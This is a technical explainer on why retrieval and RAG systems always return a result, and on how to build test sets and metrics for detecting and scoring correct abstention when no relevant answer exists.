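# Teaching retrieval and ranking systems to report that no relevant answer exists

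## Why a ranking system always returns something

Information retrieval is the field of finding items in a large collection that meet a need expressed as a query. A candidate is any item a retrieval system can return, such as a document, a passage, a person in a database or a hypothesis about a fault. Most modern systems score candidates on how well each fits the query, rank them by score and return the top of the list.

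Ranking works when the collection holds something suitable. When a query is unanswerable, meaning that no candidate qualifies, the system still ranks one first and shows it to the user in the same format as a good result. Such a system lacks abstention, which is a report that it found nothing that qualifies. This problem has become more serious since developers began connecting search to language models that write answers from the results, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because a poor source is harder to notice behind a fluent paragraph than in a list of links. In some uses, "nothing" is also the usual correct result. For example, a monitor that checks an AI agent's transcripts for misconduct may find none in most of them.

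The usual definition of the task leaves out abstention. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on openly built search models, quotes it: given a query, return a ranked list of k documents from a finite collection so as to maximise some measure of quality. The designer picks k, often 10 or 100, before any query arrives, so the system is not allowed to return an empty list.

### One query through the pipeline

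Suppose a firm keeps 10,000 help pages and an employee searches them for "Zanzibar parking". No page covers parking at the Zanzibar office. One page on travel expenses mentions Zanzibar once, in a list of hotel rates, and 200 pages mention parking at other sites.

The first stage is the retriever, a fast method that picks a short list from the whole collection. Many retrievers still use keyword search, and the standard formula is BM25, which *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives with its usual constants. For each query word t it multiplies a rarity weight by a count that levels off as the word repeats:

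score = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · length / average length))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is how often the word occurs in the page, N is the number of pages, n is the number of pages containing the word, k₁ is typically 1.5 and b is 0.75. A page that shares no word with the query scores zero. A keyword engine that drops zero scores therefore returns nothing only when no page contains any of the query's words, so the single mention of Zanzibar is enough to produce a result.

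Embedding search has no such exception. An embedding model turns the query and each page into a vector, and the retriever keeps the k pages whose vectors are closest to the query's, usually by cosine similarity. Every page has some cosine similarity to every query, so there are always k nearest pages. In the example, they would probably be about parking somewhere else.

Systems that run both searches must then merge the two lists, and merging can discard the information in the scores. Min-max normalisation replaces each score in a list with (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest). Singh and Pandey point out in *Beyond Top-K*, their slides on the search engine OpenSearch, that this gives the top result 1.0 even if every result is useless. Reciprocal rank fusion, the other common method, ignores the scores and adds up 1/(60 + rank) for each page across the two lists. A page that comes first in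 both gets 2/61, about 0.033, however bad it is.

The reranker comes next. It is a slower model that reads the query together with each short-listed page and reorders the list. Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, tested two commercial services as rerankers. For each of 300 scientific claims, each service returned a probability that a document bears on the claim. Reranking the top 50 documents by that probability raised nDCG@10, a measure that rewards relevant documents near the top, from 0.64 to 0.75 with one service and 0.78 with the other. But Tatar and Şener used the probabilities only for sorting, with no cutoff for removing documents. One service gave many documents a probability of exactly zero, and those documents stayed in the list, sorted alphabetically by document ID. *Pix2Evidence* (2026), a RAG system for text and images, also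 selects by rank. Its reranker derives a score from a model's "yes" and "no" outputs, and the system passes the k highest-scoring results to the next stage.

That last stage is the answering model, the language model that writes the reply. Because it can produce any text, it is the first component that can report that the pages do not cover the question. But it also receives k passages that look like the results of a successful search, and it may answer from them even when they are irrelevant. In a demonstration, Singh and Pandey asked a property-management assistant for the best restaurant near Times Square, and the version without safeguards invented a recommendation from the amenities listed for its buildings.

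### Why the best score does not reveal absence

Returning nothing when the top score is low is an obvious remedy, but it fails badly in the help-page example because the correct page for one query scores lower than irrelevant pages for another. Suppose a second employee types "reset password", and 2,000 pages contain "reset" and 3,000 contain "password". The correct page has average length and contains each word three times, so its BM25 score is (1.61 + 1.20) × 1.67, or 4.7. For "Zanzibar parking", the hotel-rates page, also of average length, scores 8.8 from one mention of a very rare word, and a page that mentions parking three times scores 6.5.

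| Query | Does a qualifying page exist? | Best page | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| reset password | yes | password instructions | 4.7 |
| Zanzibar parking | no | hotel rates | 8.8 |

Better writing would not solve the password page's problem, because the count factor can never exceed k₁ + 1 = 2.5. No page can score above about 7.0 for "reset password", however well it fits. Most of the difference in scores comes from how rare the query's words are, which has nothing to do with whether an answer exists. For this reason, *Problem-Oriented Segmentation and Retrieval* (2024), whose task requires marking stretches of a tutoring session that match no worksheet problem, treats raw BM25 scores as meaningful only within a single query.

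Embedding scores have a fixed range, which makes them look more comparable. The trouble there lies in the training. Dense retrievers, the kind that compare vectors, typically learn from a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) states in its plain form. For a query with one relevant document scoring s⁺ and a set of documents (the relevant one included) scoring s₁, s₂ and so on,

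L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, is a constant that sharpens or softens the comparison. The fraction is a softmax: it turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Now add a constant c to every score of this query. The numerator gains a factor exp(c/τ), every term of the denominator gains the same factor, and the factors cancel. Another way to see it is to rewrite the loss, as *RD-Suite* (2023) does for the ranking version, so that only differences remain:

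L = log Σⱼ exp((sⱼ − s⁺)/τ)

With τ = 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.41 when the first document is the relevant one, and so do scores of 12, 11 and 10. The constant added to the scores can be different for each query, so the loss constrains the differences between scores within a query but lets the overall level of the scores vary between queries.

Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022), in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, give a softmax loss's target for each document as its probability of being relevant divided by the sum of those probabilities over the list. If two documents have probabilities 0.9 and 0.09, the target for the first is 0.9/0.99, or 0.91. The target is also 0.91 if the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, even though both documents are then almost certainly irrelevant. A query with no relevant document has no target,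 because the probabilities sum to zero and the division is undefined. Such queries seldom reach training anyway. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, removed from their training data every query for which no relevant document scored above a set threshold.

The invariance is exact for the loss but only approximate for a trained model, because one network produces all the vectors and cannot shift one query's scores without affecting others. Some recipes also add terms that break the symmetry. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the text-only predecessor, whose loss includes similarities between pairs of queries and between pairs of documents in the denominator, so a constant added only to query-document scores no longer cancels. Li and colleagues dropped those terms in their second training stage because retrieval improved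 without them, but for one kind of data they kept a loss that compares pairs across different queries. Some information about the overall level of a query's scores can therefore survive, although the main retrieval objective does not require it.

Embedding models can give unrelated texts high cosine similarities. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a discussion thread about an E5 model, GiliGold reported 0.75 for a sentence on company profits against one on painting, and 0.85 for "beautiful" against "wound", so scores for unrelated text differed by 0.1 between the two pairs. With a different model, a user in the thread *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH* got 0.84 for a fitting sentence and 0.79 for a string of random letters. The documentation of *e5 large* attributes its narrow range of scores, roughly 0.7 to 1.0, to a temperature of 0.01 and advises users to rely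 on the order of scores rather than their values.

The E5 developer who replied to GiliGold thought a threshold could still work, since a narrow band of scores can be stretched. Stretching fixes the narrowness, but it doesn't help when the baseline score changes with the query. *Matching Meaning at Scale* (2026) reports this problem in a search of eighteenth-century texts for echoes of John Locke. Scores of significant and insignificant hits overlapped, and the level that separated them shifted drastically from one quotation to the next.

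### Rerankers trained on yes and no

Many rerankers learn from a different loss. The developer shows the model one query and one document with the label "relevant" or "not relevant", and the loss for that pair is

L = −y · log σ(s) − (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(s))

where y is 1 for relevant and 0 otherwise, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) squeezes the score into a probability. Nothing cancels here. For the same three documents, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a total loss of 2.1, and scores of 12, 11 and 10 give 21, because the model now assigns two irrelevant documents a near-certain "yes". The loss reaches its minimum when σ(s) equals the true probability of relevance, and a query whose documents are all irrelevant is an ordinary training example that pushes every score down. The Qwen rerankers work this way. They ask a language model whether the document meets the query's requirements and compare its scores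 for "yes" and "no" as the next word.

Bai and colleagues trained the same small network with each loss on Web30K, a public set of about 31,500 web-search queries. They used nDCG@10 to measure how well the network ordered results, and log loss, which penalizes confident wrong probabilities, to measure how accurate its scores were as probabilities.

| Training | nDCG@10 (higher is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
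|---|---|---|
| softmax | 0.4578 | 23.77 |
| softmax, then Platt scaling | 0.4578 | 0.61 |
| yes/no | 0.4626 | 0.60 |

Platt scaling converts the scores to probabilities afterwards, using one slope and one intercept for all queries. It corrected their average level but did not change the ordering. On two other datasets, the softmax model ordered documents better than the yes/no model, which helps explain why developers keep using softmax. Bai and colleagues also found that combining a yes/no loss with a compatible list loss gave the best ordering on all three datasets, with log losses close to the yes/no model's, so a designer need not sacrifice accurate probabilities for good ordering.

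Pipelines often discard the learned score level. In their final stage, Li and colleagues train the embedding model to imitate the reranker, but they first apply a softmax to the reranker's scores across each query's documents, which removes the level.

A learned level can also be a poor one. *MemReranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most scores from BGE-Reranker, an open model, are close to 0.00, which makes a workable threshold very hard to find. It also raises the more basic objection that a passage can match a query closely in meaning and still lack the fact that would answer it. For example, a page on parking at the Lisbon office might well earn a "yes" for relevance without containing the answer.

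### Two errors, and two properties of a score

A system that can abstain can make two kinds of error besides the ordinary ranking error of returning the wrong page when the right one was available. It gives a false answer when it returns a candidate although none qualifies, and it makes a needless abstention when it declines although a qualifying candidate exists. In a monitor or an audit, these errors are called a false alarm and a miss, respectively. A system that never abstains makes no needless abstentions but gives a false answer to every unanswerable query.

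The simplest way to allow abstention is to set a cut-off, a confidence level below which the system declines to answer. Raising the cut-off reduces false answers but increases needless abstentions. No cut-off handles both help-page queries correctly. If it is below 4.7, the system gives a false answer about Zanzibar. If it is above 8.8, the system needlessly declines the password question. Between those values, it makes both errors.

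How well a cut-off can work depends on how reliably good cases score higher than bad ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A system that reports 70% confidence on every query and is right on 70% of them has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so no cut-off can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Another system might report 98% whenever an answer exists and 95% whenever none does. It is poorly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1 and a cut-off at 96% makes no errors.

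Platt scaling with a positive slope changes only calibration. It maps every score through the same increasing curve, so 8.8 stays above 4.7 and AUROC does not change. Papers do not always distinguish calibration from AUROC. For example, *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues, 2026) discusses "confidence calibration" but measures AUROC, which was only slightly better than guessing for the top scores of 14 retrievers.

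### Where a system can decide to abstain

A pipeline offers four places for the decision, and they differ in what the system knows by then.

- On the retriever's scores, before any slower model runs. This costs almost nothing and relies on the numbers least likely to carry a level.
- At the reranker. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Reranking*, define a ranker with one extra output: it returns its ranking if a confidence value computed from the scores exceeds a cut-off, and otherwise returns a symbol for abstention. Their method needs only the scores, so it works on a model behind a commercial interface. A developer who can retrain the model could instead add a null option, an explicit "none of these" that has its own score and competes with the real candidates.
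- On the evidence. A separate check reads the selected passages and judges whether they contain enough to answer. Here the Lisbon parking page should fail, even if it passed for relevance.
- In the answering model, which can decline in its own words. It can also answer from what it learned in training when the passages hold nothing.

Every decision after the first stage depends on the retriever's short list. As Tatar and Şener note, a reranker cannot recover a document that is missing from its candidates, and neither can an evidence check or an answering model that reads only those candidates. If the retriever misses the only page that answers the question, the later stages may be right to reject all 50 pages they receive, but the system will still have abstained needlessly.

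## Deciding what counts as "no answer" and building a test for it

To measure abstention, we first have to decide which queries a system should abstain on. A search can fail to find a relevant answer for several reasons, which call for different replies. The table gives five of these reasons, using variations on the help-page example.

| What is wrong | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is not in the collection | "Zanzibar parking", when no page covers it | Reports that the search found nothing and names what it searched |
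| The fact is there, but the retriever missed it | The same query, when a page headed "Leaving your car in Stone Town" covers it | Comes after another search in different words |
| Related passages lack the fact | "Where do I get a Zanzibar parking permit?", when a page says only that staff need one | Passes on what the page establishes and names the gap |
| The query rests on a false premise | "Which floor of the Zanzibar garage is for visitors?", when a page states that the office has no garage | Corrects the premise and cites the page |
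| No answer exists | "Is the Zanzibar office nicer than Lisbon's?" | Explains that no document could settle it |

When a search finds nothing, the system cannot determine whether the fact is missing from the corpus or the retriever missed it. It should therefore report only what the search found, as in "I found no page about parking in Zanzibar." Replying "The Zanzibar office has no parking" would be premise denial, which means asserting that something does not exist when the system only lacks information about it. To correct a false premise, the system needs a page that contradicts it.

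Test builders can also mistake a lack of evidence that something exists for evidence that it doesn't. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, a framework that generates unanswerable requests for any collection. One of its false-premise items is a question about when the first Disney resort in Georgia was established. The source passage reports only that no announcements or land deals point to Disney building around Atlanta, but the item's explanation treats this as proof that Georgia has no Disney resort. Georgia has none, but the passage doesn't establish that. A developer who tuned a system on such items would reward it for denying premises without enough evidence.

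Lists of "unanswerable" queries often include cases that have little to do with a missing answer. "Who was the Prime Minister in 1956?", another of Peng and colleagues' items, has one answer for every country that had a prime minister, so the system should ask which country. Their categories also cover requests for a photo from a text-only system and harmful requests. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, separates three grounds for declining: the query has no answer, the model is not confident enough, or answering would conflict with human values. Only the first concerns what the collection holds. The other cases are better left out of a test for "nothing found", or at least scored separately, because a ranker that learns to decline ambiguous queries learns to decline when it has several good candidates.

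The test's builder must also decide which replies are acceptable before counting errors. For out-of-database requests, Peng and colleagues accept either a refusal or a remark that the knowledge base lacks the data. For underspecified requests, their written criteria allow a plain refusal, but the prompt for their judging model gives "I don't know" as an example of an unacceptable reply to the Prime Minister question. The mix of cases matters too, because an average over all categories mostly reflects how many of each the builder included. When GPT-4o answered from a collection built for the TriviaQA quiz questions, 81% of its replies to out-of-database requests were acceptable, against 17% for underspecified ones.

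### Ways to make unanswerable queries

A query is unanswerable only relative to some body of text, and the published test sets use very different ones.

| Test set | Size | Text that lacks the answer | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2001 | 49 questions | the whole document set | assessors know of no answer |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53,775 questions | one paragraph | 93 of 100 sampled questions were truly unanswerable |
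| NoMIRACL | 24,825 queries in 18 languages | up to ten retrieved passages | over 80% agreement on relevance |
| UAEval4RAG | 600 requests per collection, in six categories | six retrieved chunks, for out-of-database requests | 92% of 100 sampled requests fitted their category |
| RefusalBench | 1,600 single-passage and 1,506 multi-passage items, some answerable | the supplied passages | 93.1% and 88.3% of 180 sampled items passed |

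The oldest of these comes from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. In 2001 the organisers of its question-answering track stopped guaranteeing that every question had an answer in the collection. As Ellen Voorhees explains in NIST's *Proceedings*, a system could now return "NIL" to indicate that the collection contained no answer. NIST lists 49 questions for which NIL was the correct response and describes them as having "no known correct answer". The word "known" is needed because nobody can read a whole news archive to confirm that an answer is missing.

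Having people write unanswerable questions about a passage avoids that problem, because a person can read one paragraph in full. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to read Wikipedia paragraphs and write up to five questions that each one could not answer. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph, on the US Endangered Species Act, mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph never names the treaty, but the Bald Eagle Protection Act is a plausible wrong answer. For both people and models, about half the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible one.

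These questions test reading but are of little use for evaluating search. In *Knowing When You Don't Know*, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) instead used search results to build a test set called NoMIRACL. Native speakers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question prompted by it. A retriever then fetched up to ten passages, and annotators judged each one. If they rejected every passage, the query went into the "non-relevant" part of the set. For example, for "What does the AC button on a calculator stand for?", the retriever found Wikipedia's page on calculators, which did not explain the button. These queries are more natural than questions written to be impossible, although in some cases the retriever found nothing relevant only because of a spelling mistake.

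Peng and colleagues automated the search for missing facts. Their program extracts key phrases from a collection, finds recent news on the same subjects, and has a language model turn each article into a question and answer. It then retrieves the six closest chunks from the original collection and has a model answer the question from those. If this answer does not match the one from the news, the question counts as out-of-database. One example is a request for a step-by-step guide to creating a social media account with Wheel of Names, an online tool that picks names at random. The procedure takes little work and fits any collection, but a mismatch can also mean that the model overlooked the answer or that the collection gives a different correct one. The 92% in the table does not rule out these errors, because it measures whether requests and their explanations fitted the category definitions,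 which is a weaker check than searching the collection.

Another approach is to start with answerable questions and alter them or their passages. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) begins with 100 questions for each of its two sets, chosen because strong models already answered them well. It then applies 176 written recipes for altering the question or the passage. The recipes cover ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, requests for opinions, and mismatches in level of detail, such as asking for a city's average income when the text gives two people's salaries. Each recipe has one of three intensities. At the lowest, a competent reader can still answer, so the set also catches systems that decline too readily.

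Language models did the rewriting, and an item was kept only if every model on the panel approved it. The panel was needed because, on the single-passage set, models approved 91.0% of their own items on average but only 82.1% of each other's. Models easily produced contradictions and requests for opinions, but missing information, the defect that a test of absence most needs, was among the hardest for them to produce.

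Dates can guarantee more simply that a collection lacks the answer. NoMIRACL includes the query "What is the name of the winner of the Abel Prize of 2022?", but its English Wikipedia text predates the award, so the answer can't be there. Dates can also help keep answers out of a model's training data. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) took passages from Wikipedia articles created after July 2026 and had a language model write one answerable question and up to two unanswerable ones about each. After filtering, they had 1,006 groups of questions. A model that answers these questions correctly has probably used the passage, whereas with older text it may be recalling what it learned in training.

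### Where scores stand

Most of the published scores on these sets are for models that are now outdated. On SQuAD 2.0, the best of the three models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66.3 on F1, which measures word overlap and gives full marks for a correct abstention. People scored 89.5, and a program that always abstained would score 48.9. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that a system had reached 83 by 2019. On NoMIRACL, GPT-4 incorrectly reported an answer for 35.5% of the queries that had none in the retrieved passages.

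In 2025, the best model on RefusalBench gave the right reason for declining on 73.0% of the single-passage items that called for a refusal. The best score on the multi-passage items was 47.4%. Models declined more often than these figures suggest, because a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure.

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to judge whether passages from six datasets were sufficient to answer the questions paired with them. On SQuAD 2.0 it scored 0.799 on a paired measure where guessing gives 0.5. For a model that answers only yes or no, that measure equals the average of its accuracy on sufficient passages and its accuracy on insufficient ones, so it was wrong about a fifth of the time. Judging sufficiency is a different task from answering the question, so this score isn't comparable to the old F1 scores.

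### How a test gives away its labels

A high score on any of these sets means little if a system can guess the label without checking for an answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues required plausible wrong answers for this reason. They also tried making unanswerable questions automatically, either by pairing questions with other paragraphs from the same article or by swapping words in existing questions by rule. The best model scored 83.0 and 89.6 on these, respectively, but 67.6 on the development portion of the human-written set.

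Chen and colleagues measured the problem more directly while building pairs to test a sufficiency detector called RINSE. Each pair has a sufficient side and an insufficient side. Their measure, pairwise accuracy, is the share of pairs in which a signal scores the sufficient side higher, with ties counting as half. It is AUROC computed within groups of related items. They applied it to signals that have nothing to do with sufficiency, such as the share of the question's words that appear in the passage. This word overlap separates SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions from unrelated questions with an accuracy of 0.993, but its accuracy is only 0.573 against the unanswerable questions that people wrote about the same passage.

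They build pairs in three ways, illustrated with the question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" One passage says Bong Joon-ho directed the film, and another says he was born in 1969. The two passages together are sufficient to answer the question.

| Construction | What changes | What may leak |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The birth-year passage disappears | The insufficient side has fewer passages |
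| Substitution | A passage about the film's 2019 award replaces it | The new passage may share fewer words with the question |
| Question swap | The passages stay, but the question becomes where the director was born | The wording of the question |

For deletion, the paper uses NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events whose evidence sets range from one to 120 passages. Because the sizes vary so much, the number of passages predicts the label poorly, scoring only 0.563. On IIRC, another of the paper's datasets, where each question comes with its own evidence, counting passages scores 0.891, which would be a good score for many published detectors.

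Replacing a passage keeps the number of passages fixed, but other clues can still reveal which sets lack an answer. Chen and colleagues took HotpotQA questions, which need facts from at least two passages, and replaced one needed passage with a passage from a different question. The replacement typically covered 4.6% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, while the original had covered 44.8%. The coverage of the least-covered passage in each set was therefore enough to tell sufficient sets from insufficient ones with an accuracy of 0.941. The researchers shuffled the passages so that position would not also reveal the replacement.

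Padding both sides with the same passages can remove one cue and leave others. When Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages to both sides, the coverage signal fell to 0.510, because one of the added passages was usually the worst-covered in both sets. But the original replacement was still there, and a simple classifier that read the passages without seeing the question still scored 0.743. Matching pairs on one feature can also leave them different on another. In 831 of 832 NeoQA pairs with equal numbers of supporting passages, the sufficient side had fewer passages overall. A small model that judged sufficiency with a yes or no scored 0.112 on those pairs, far below guessing, possibly because it favoured larger sets.

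When unanswerable examples are made by swapping the question, its wording can reveal the label. A classifier that saw only the question scored 0.607 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.656 on the fresh Wikipedia set, even though Chen and colleagues had already removed the most predictable 8% of groups from the Wikipedia set three times. Word coverage predicts the label even better on that set, scoring 0.939, probably because of how the questions were written. The writing model often inserted a name, and an automatic check confirmed that the name was absent from the passage, which makes the label more reliable but also easier to guess.

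Pairs don't show whether scores are comparable across queries. Suppose a scorer gives the password query 4.7 when its answer page is in the index and 3.0 when it is not, and gives the Zanzibar query 9.5 with a proper parking page and 8.8 without one. Both pairs are in the right order, so pairwise accuracy is perfect. But no single cut-off works for both queries, because the Zanzibar query scores higher without an answer (8.8) than the password query does with one (4.7). AUROC across the two queries is only 0.75. A builder needs pairs to test whether a system responds to the evidence, and also a pooled set of different queries to test whether one cut-off works across them.

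### Answers that are still there

The opposite mistake is to label a query unanswerable when the collection contains an answer in a document nobody checked. Thakur and colleagues judged at most ten passages per query. That is enough to test an answering model that receives only those passages, but not a whole search system, because a relevant passage could be ranked 11th or lower.

Judging only the top results can mislabel many queries as unanswerable. Suppose 200 of 1,000 queries are truly unanswerable, and the retriever puts a qualifying page in the top ten for 90% of the other 800. Judges who read only the top ten will label 280 queries unanswerable, and 80 of those labels, or 29%, will be wrong. If only 50 queries are truly unanswerable, 95 of the 145 labels will be wrong. These errors also penalise systems with better retrievers, which will find some of the overlooked pages and answer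 correctly, only to have those answers marked as false.

NoMIRACL's labels also seem to depend on more than the queries. In its test portion, 76% of the Yoruba queries are in the non-relevant part, compared with 13% of the Finnish ones. Some of that gap presumably comes from the smaller Yoruba Wikipedia and some from how well the retriever handles each language. Because of the gap, a system tested on the pooled data could do quite well by recognising the language. Thakur and colleagues limited this effect in their experiments by sampling at most 250 queries per language from each part.

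Deleting evidence does not always make a question unanswerable. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) uses 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants infer the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. For each example, Majmudar and Filatova counted the questions that depend on a word found only in that example, then deleted the example with the highest count from each puzzle. In a puzzle about Pali, this removed the only occurrence of *hoti* ("is"), which two questions need. By this measure, the deletions made 46 of the 53 puzzles partly unsolvable, but not the other seven.

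Three frontier models were told to abstain when information was insufficient, but they rarely did, and they often answered correctly. They may have remembered the published puzzles, or worked out the missing word from related forms, which the word count cannot detect. In the second case, the puzzle was wrongly labeled unanswerable, and the model was right to answer. A test that counts every answer as a failure cannot distinguish these cases, so it helps to record whether an answer to a supposedly unanswerable query was correct.

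### Building a test set on one's own collection

None of the published sets can replace a test on the collection a system will search. The following procedure draws on what worked in those sets.

1. Write down what makes a candidate qualify, with some borderline examples, and decide whether "unanswerable" means absent from the collection or absent from the short list. Decide which reply counts as correct for each kind of absence.

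2. Collect a few hundred real queries, from search logs if there are any, and have people judge the results. These show how often users ask for things the collection lacks, which no artificial set can reveal. Keep that proportion on record even if the final test uses equal numbers.

3. Make matched pairs by removing pages from the index. For an answerable query, find every page that contains the answer, take them all out, and run the retriever again. It will fill the gaps with its next-best pages, so both sides have the same number of passages and the replacements resemble the query. MuSiQue, a multi-step question set whose makers used a retriever to choose the distracting passages, shows the benefit: the coverage signal that scored 0.941 on the HotpotQA pairs scores 0.524 there.

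4. Have people write near misses. Show them a page and ask for questions that it seems to answer but does not, with a plausible wrong answer present. The same people should write answerable questions about the same pages, so that style does not separate the two groups. If a language model drafts the questions, use different models to check them.

5. Search hard for every supposed absence. Run keyword search, embedding search and several rewordings of the query, then judge the combined results well past the depth that the live system uses. Someone who knows the collection should look at whatever remains. The label then means "no known answer", as it did at TREC.

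6. Have a second person relabel at least 100 of the unanswerable queries. If 7% turn out to be answerable, as in the SQuAD 2.0 sample, a flawless system will appear to give false answers 7% of the time, and differences between systems below that level deserve little trust.

7. Try to predict the labels by cheating. Score each item by passage count and word overlap, and train simple classifiers on the questions alone and the passages alone, keeping related items in the same fold. Where one of these does much better than 0.5, rebuild the items or report its score next to the system's.

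8. Divide the data into a part for tuning and a part for the final test, with all versions of a question on the same side, and report each kind of absence separately. With 300 unanswerable queries, a measured false-answer rate of 5% carries a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way. Splitting those 300 across five kinds of absence leaves 60 each, and the margin grows to about 5.5 points.

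## Scoring a system that is allowed to decline

Suppose the firm with the help pages builds a test of 1,000 queries, of which 700 have a qualifying page and 300 have none. The search returns its top page if its confidence is above a cut-off and otherwise returns nothing. Here is one plausible set of results.

| | Right page | Wrong page | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 answerable queries | 560 | 70 | 70 needless abstentions |
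| 300 unanswerable queries | – | 60 false answers | 240 correct abstentions |

The 70 wrong pages in the top row are ordinary ranking errors, but a tester who checks only whether the system answered or abstained would count them as successes. Published definitions also differ on how to treat them. Wen and colleagues list abstention recall as the share of cases calling for abstention in which the system abstained. Their formula counts these ranking errors among those cases, since abstaining would have been better than returning a wrong page, and gives 240/370, or 65%. A tester who counts only the unanswerable queries gets 240/300, or 80%, from the same results.

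Four rates describe most of the table.

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-answer rate | 60/300 = 20% | When nothing qualifies, how often does the system return something? | Never answer |
| Needless-abstention rate | 70/700 = 10% | When an answer exists, how often does the system stay silent? | Always answer, however badly |
| Coverage | 690/1,000 = 69% | How often does a user get any result? | Always answer |
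| Accuracy on attempted queries | 560/690 = 81% | How far can a user trust a result? | Answer only the easiest queries |

No rate should appear alone, because each has a trivial way to reach a perfect score. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stress test of 100 questions that all call for abstention, so its "correct" score is simply the abstention rate, and a program that always abstained would score 100%. Such a program could not pass the paper's separate 50-item test, which has a mix of cases. Accuracy on attempted queries doesn't show how many queries a system declined. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting abstention rates next to accuracy because 85% accuracy means something different at 5% abstention than at 40%. If the accuracy is measured on attempted queries, a system that abstains on 5% gives about 808 right answers per 1,000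 queries, and one that abstains on 40% gives 510.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Plain accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of queries. The help-page search scores 56%. Without the cut-off, the system always answers. If 40 of the 70 needless abstentions then become right answers and 30 become wrong ones, accuracy rises to 60%, although the system now gives 300 false answers instead of 60. Abstaining can never raise plain accuracy, because an abstention scores zero, the same as an error, and a guess is sometimes right.

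Most tests of language models give no credit for answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found this in nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined. The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Two models can also have identical accuracy and very different error rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, but Llama fabricated 30.0% of its descriptions and Gemma 58.7%. Llama's abstentions account for most of the difference.

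An obvious fix is to count correct abstentions as successes. The help-page search then scores (560 + 240)/1,000, or 80%, compared with 60% for the version that always answers and 30% for a system that never answers. But this score depends heavily on how many unanswerable queries the tester included. The next table changes only the mix of answerable and unanswerable queries, keeping each system's behaviour on each kind fixed.

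| Share of unanswerable queries | Always answers | Uses the cut-off | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 80% | 5% |
| 30% | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| 50% | 43% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 80% | 90% |

Always answering scores highest when fewer than about 7% of queries are unanswerable, and never answering scores highest when more than 80% are. A vendor could therefore choose which system wins by choosing the mix of queries. The false-answer and needless-abstention rates don't depend on the mix, since each is measured on only one kind of query. A buyer can calculate the score for their own mix from these two rates, the share of wrong pages, and an estimate of how often real users ask for something missing.

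### Curves that cover every cut-off

All the figures so far depend on one cut-off. To judge the confidence score itself, testers vary the cut-off across its whole range. Here are four cut-offs for the help-page search.

| Cut-off | Right | Wrong page | False answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 600 | 100 | 300 | 100% | 40% |
| low | 585 | 85 | 180 | 85% | 31% |
| moderate | 560 | 70 | 60 | 69% | 19% |
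| strict | 380 | 12 | 8 | 40% | 5% |

Risk here is the share of returned results that are wrong, or one minus the accuracy on attempted queries. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage and shows what error rate to accept in order to answer a given share of queries. If the confidence score were random, risk would stay at 40% at every coverage. A perfect score would rank all 600 right answers first, so risk would be zero up to 60% coverage and then climb to 40% at full coverage.

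The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, where lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret the area as the average risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random. For the help-page search, the area is about 0.15 if errors are spread evenly between the settings in the table. A random confidence score would give 0.40. A perfect one would give 0.09 rather than zero, because the ranker is wrong on 400 queries regardless of the confidence score.

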